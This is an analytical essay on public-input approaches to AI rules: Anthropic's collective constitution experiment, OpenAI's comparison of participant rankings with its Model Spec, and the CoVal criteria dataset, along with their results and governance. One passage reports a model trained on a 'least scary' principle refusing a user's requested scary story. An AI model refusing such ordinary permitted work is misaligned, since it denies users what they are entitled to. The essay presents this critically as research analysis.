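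Merging similar statements changes how much influence an idea has, because training draws principles at random and an idea that appears in several principles comes up more often. Participants' six statements about avoiding harm became three, whereas the company's constitution uses the word "harmless" six times. Huang and colleagues merged duplicates because people had submitted similar ideas without seeing everyone else's, so repetition was a poor guide to importance. That is reasonable, but the final list doesn't show that some principles had much more support than others. Drawing higher-scoring principles more often, an alternative the researchers mention, would have kept this information.

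Rewriting can also change what a rule does. One principle reads "Choose the response that is least scary." When a user asked for a very scary story about death, the model trained on the public constitution refused, while the one trained on the company's constitution wrote the story. Whoever proposed the rule may have meant only that an AI should not frighten people who haven't asked to be frightened.

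Another principle favours answers that indicate "learning from mistakes and improvement". When asked whether it could learn new things, the public model replied that it was designed to learn continuously. The other model correctly answered that its responses did not change with new experiences. The public constitution also calls for truthful answers, but it doesn't specify which principle takes priority when two conflict. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that they left such trade-offs to the model.

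The selection removed the clearest disagreements. It excluded one statement that put the common good above individual rights and another that put individual liberty above collective welfare, because neither had enough support in both groups. Most statements had a large majority on one side, which Huang and colleagues see as evidence of common ground that could cross partisan divides. The vote supports this only for rules as general as "be fair and impartial". Huang and colleagues accept that people may agree on a principle but disagree about how to apply it, and PRISM's participants did mean several different things by truthfulness.

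### What the public constitution changed

Huang and colleagues trained two models that differed only in their constitutions. Both had the same starting model, human ratings of helpfulness, training prompts, number of steps and random seed, so the comparison is much better controlled than most in this field. Elo scores, borrowed from chess, come from human raters who talked to two models at once and picked the better reply.

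| Measure | Public constitution | Company constitution |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 72.3% | 72.4% |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 85.6% | 85.2% |
| Helpfulness, Elo | 6 | 8 |
| Harmlessness, Elo | 0 | 22 |
| Social bias (BBQ), nine dimensions | Lower on all nine | Higher on all nine |
| Match with US political groups (OpinionQA) | 2–3 points lower for every group | 2–3 points higher for every group |

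The capability scores are practically equal. A 22-point Elo lead means raters prefer the higher-scoring model about 53% of the time, and this difference was barely statistically significant.

The OpinionQA result matters most here because few studies have remeasured the opinion gap after changing whose views guide training. Rules written and chosen by a broad sample of Americans made the model's answers match American opinion slightly less well. The drop was similar for respondents from very conservative to very liberal, so the model did not shift toward either side.

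Huang and colleagues think the public model scored lower because it more often declined to give political opinions. This would follow from the constitution, which repeatedly calls for unbiased answers that cover all sides. If they are right, the model scored lower on the opinion-gap measure because it did what participants asked. They did not test this explanation, which they could have done, for instance by scoring only the questions both models answered. They also trained each model only once, so some of the difference could be chance. The agreement between groups does little to rule this out, because every group's score comes from the same set of answers.

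The same habit might explain part of the improvement on bias. BBQ includes questions that can't be answered from the text provided, such as which of two people did something wrong, and counts a stereotyped guess as bias. A model that more readily answers that it can't tell will score better. Huang and colleagues suggest that the principle about accessibility for disabled people may explain why bias fell most for disability. But that is one of 75 principles, so random draws would apply it to only about 1.3% of comparisons, and the training prompts were the company's usual ones about harmful content.

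The public model took a position on some controversial topics. It said the moon landings were real, while the other model declined to give a view. It also said dogfighting should be banned, while the other model asked to change the subject. The researchers think the public's emphasis on objectivity made the model more likely to state well-supported facts and less likely to take sides in politics. They chose prompts likely to bring out differences between the models, so these examples don't show how often the models differ in ordinary use.

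They also didn't directly measure how well either model follows its constitution. *C3AI* (2025) observes that nobody had yet studied how closely models trained this way follow a specific principle. A developer therefore can't assume that a rule with 90% support changes a model's behaviour as its supporters expected.

The public model was a research model, and Anthropic did not replace its own constitution with the public one. But when it released Claude 3 in 2024, Anthropic reported that it had added a principle from this research, on respect for disability rights.

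### How OpenAI compared people's choices with its rules

OpenAI started with its existing Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, from firm safety rules to defaults that users can override. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (2025) reports that pilot studies with about 1,000 people informed some earlier changes. OpenAI published the results of another exercise in August 2025.

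For OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), about 1,000 people in 19 countries each judged answers to between 5 and 20 prompts. About a third lived in the United States, and all could read English. They did not read the Model Spec. For each prompt, they ranked four answers and explained their choices. Three of the answers were written to express different opinions about the best reply, and the fourth came from GPT-4o. Community Alignment similarly mixes varied answers with a model's default.

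OpenAI then had GPT-5 Thinking rank the same answers by applying the Model Spec. Participants agreed with this "Model Spec Ranker" about 80% of the time. Agreement was high on honesty, fairness and objectivity. Disagreements clustered around political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

The 80% figure is hard to interpret without knowing how often participants agreed with one another. If OpenAI counted pairs of answers, one obviously bad answer could by itself produce a lot of agreement. For example, four answers make six pairs, three of which include the bad answer. If participants agreed perfectly on those three pairs and 60% of the time on the others, overall agreement would be 80%.

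OpenAI also notes that GPT-5 had already learned from data about human preferences. Some of its agreement with participants may come from that training rather than from the Model Spec. Asking the same model to rank the answers without the Model Spec would show how much the document contributes to the agreement.

The researchers looked for changes to the Model Spec that would reduce the disagreements. In one method, a reasoning model read batches of rankings and explanations, proposed new wording, and kept the proposals that brought the ranker closer to participants. In the other, a researcher read the responses and proposed changes, and a model checked whether participants' explanations supported the changes. The researcher noticed things the automated method missed, for example that participants would want a model to recognise indirect signs of suicidal intent. The automated method is easier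 to extend to many more people, but OpenAI worries that a process with so many automated parts might not seem legitimate.

### Adopted, deferred and rejected

OpenAI then reviewed the proposals internally. *Enterprise AI Analysis* (2025), a summary by the AI consultancy OwnYourAI, reproduces one adopted change and describes two proposals that OpenAI did not adopt.

| Proposal | Decision | Reason |
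|---|---|---|
| Make clear that political content for a broad audience is allowed whatever the topic, politician or party | Adopted | Clarifies the existing rule |
| Allow more political content tailored to particular people or groups | Not adopted | Risk of political targeting of individuals on a large scale |
| Allow erotica for consenting adults | Deferred | Needs more research and product work on safeguards |

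Many participants supported the second and third proposals. The adopted change kept the existing ban on exploiting the characteristics of an individual or demographic group for manipulation. The proposal on erotica also matched what OpenAI already intended. Of the three, only the proposal on tailored political content would have required OpenAI to change its position, and OpenAI rejected it.

Two months later, OpenAI said it would allow erotica for adults. *Sam Altman says OpenAI isn’t the ‘moral police of the world’* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025) describes the criticism that followed and the chief executive's defence of the decision. The timing does not show whether participants' views affected the decision, since the company had been leaning that way beforehand.

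There is a good argument for rejecting the proposal on political content. Participants compared individual replies to individual prompts, so they had no reason to consider what would happen if a campaign sent millions of tailored messages. OpenAI makes this point and concludes that larger changes need more deliberation and expert advice. Tailored persuasion also affects people outside the conversation, so a user's preference for a reply carries less weight. But the resulting rule rests on OpenAI's judgement about those risks, and the company can't cite the survey to support it.

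OpenAI also said in advance that it was less likely to change rules that have more authority. Public input therefore has the most influence over defaults, which users can often override.

### Criteria written by participants

*CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, January 2026) provides more data from the same participants. Besides ranking answers, they rated criteria for a good reply from −10 ("avoid this") to 10 ("do this") and could add their own. After cleaning, the dataset covers 986 prompts and about 15,000 criteria. Some criteria conflict. For a prompt on the economics of polygyny in rural Senegal, one criterion is to avoid religious commentary and another is to include the Islamic context.

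Hitzig and colleagues released the dataset in two versions. The full version keeps the conflicts. To score an answer, they add up the criteria it meets, giving each a weight of

average rating × (number of people who rated it)^¼

Because of the fourth root, the number of people who rated a criterion has very little effect on its weight. A criterion that 16 people rated 5 on average has a weight of 10, the same as one that a single person wrote and rated 10. Each participant was the only one to rate the criterion they wrote, so one enthusiastic person can have as much influence as a moderately keen group.

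For each prompt, the shorter version keeps up to four highly rated criteria that don't conflict. It is easier to use, but the researchers warn that it often reflects the dominant views among participants.

They tested the scores on new answers with 982 people, 297 of whom had not taken part before. Across 140 prompts, people chose the higher-scoring answer a little over 60% of the time. The scores ordered about 75% of pairs the same way as the crowd's average ranking. Averaging cancels out individual differences, so a written rule can describe a crowd's preferences fairly well but still mispredict many individual choices.

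### Who has the last word

The two exercises have different targets. Like equal group voice, group-aware consensus gives each opinion group the same power regardless of size. It also multiplies the groups' levels of support together, which penalises low support in any one group and brings it closer to the worst-off target. OpenAI looked for preferences shared across a single pool of participants. There, the invented rule about encouraging people to drive less would count as popular, with 76% support, and nobody would see that most of one group did not agree with it.

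The two exercises also differ in whose views they represent. Anthropic's sample represented American adults, with the exceptions above. OpenAI's pool was more international but didn't match any particular population. About a third of it was American, compared with about 4% of the world's people. Neither exercise tried to make a model's answers match the distribution of public opinion.

In Anthropic's experiment, the researchers chose a formula and a threshold, and votes then determined which statements entered the constitution. At OpenAI, participants' rankings were evidence for proposals that staff could accept or refuse. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (March 2026) keeps that arrangement. Anyone at the company can propose a change, and staff from several departments approve the final text. Regular reasons for an update include public feedback, problems found internally,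 new policies and new products. The document describes collective alignment as something the company is investing in, but it gives participants no vote and sets no level of support that would oblige the company to act.

Some discretion is unavoidable, because somebody has to remove nonsense, merge duplicates and rule out dangerous requests, but it limits what a developer can claim. Huang and colleagues are careful not to present their participants' input as the will of the American public. They also published the votes and their code, so anyone can recalculate the constitution with a different threshold or number of groups. OpenAI released its participants' responses and gave reasons for the proposals it turned down, so outsiders can see where it overruled participants.

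Neither company described asking participants to approve the final wording, and OpenAI acknowledges that its interpretation may differ from what people meant. A second vote would be an easy check in both cases, and it would be more useful if participants saw how a model applies each rule. Someone who supported a rule against scary answers could then see the model refuse a request for a ghost story, and object.

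A developer who has found an opinion gap could use the same procedure to ask what the model should do about it. For each question with a large gap, participants could see an answer that takes the majority's side, one that sets out the main positions and one that declines, and vote for the kind they want. Counting the votes separately for each opinion group would show whether people who disagree about the issue still agree on how the model should handle it.
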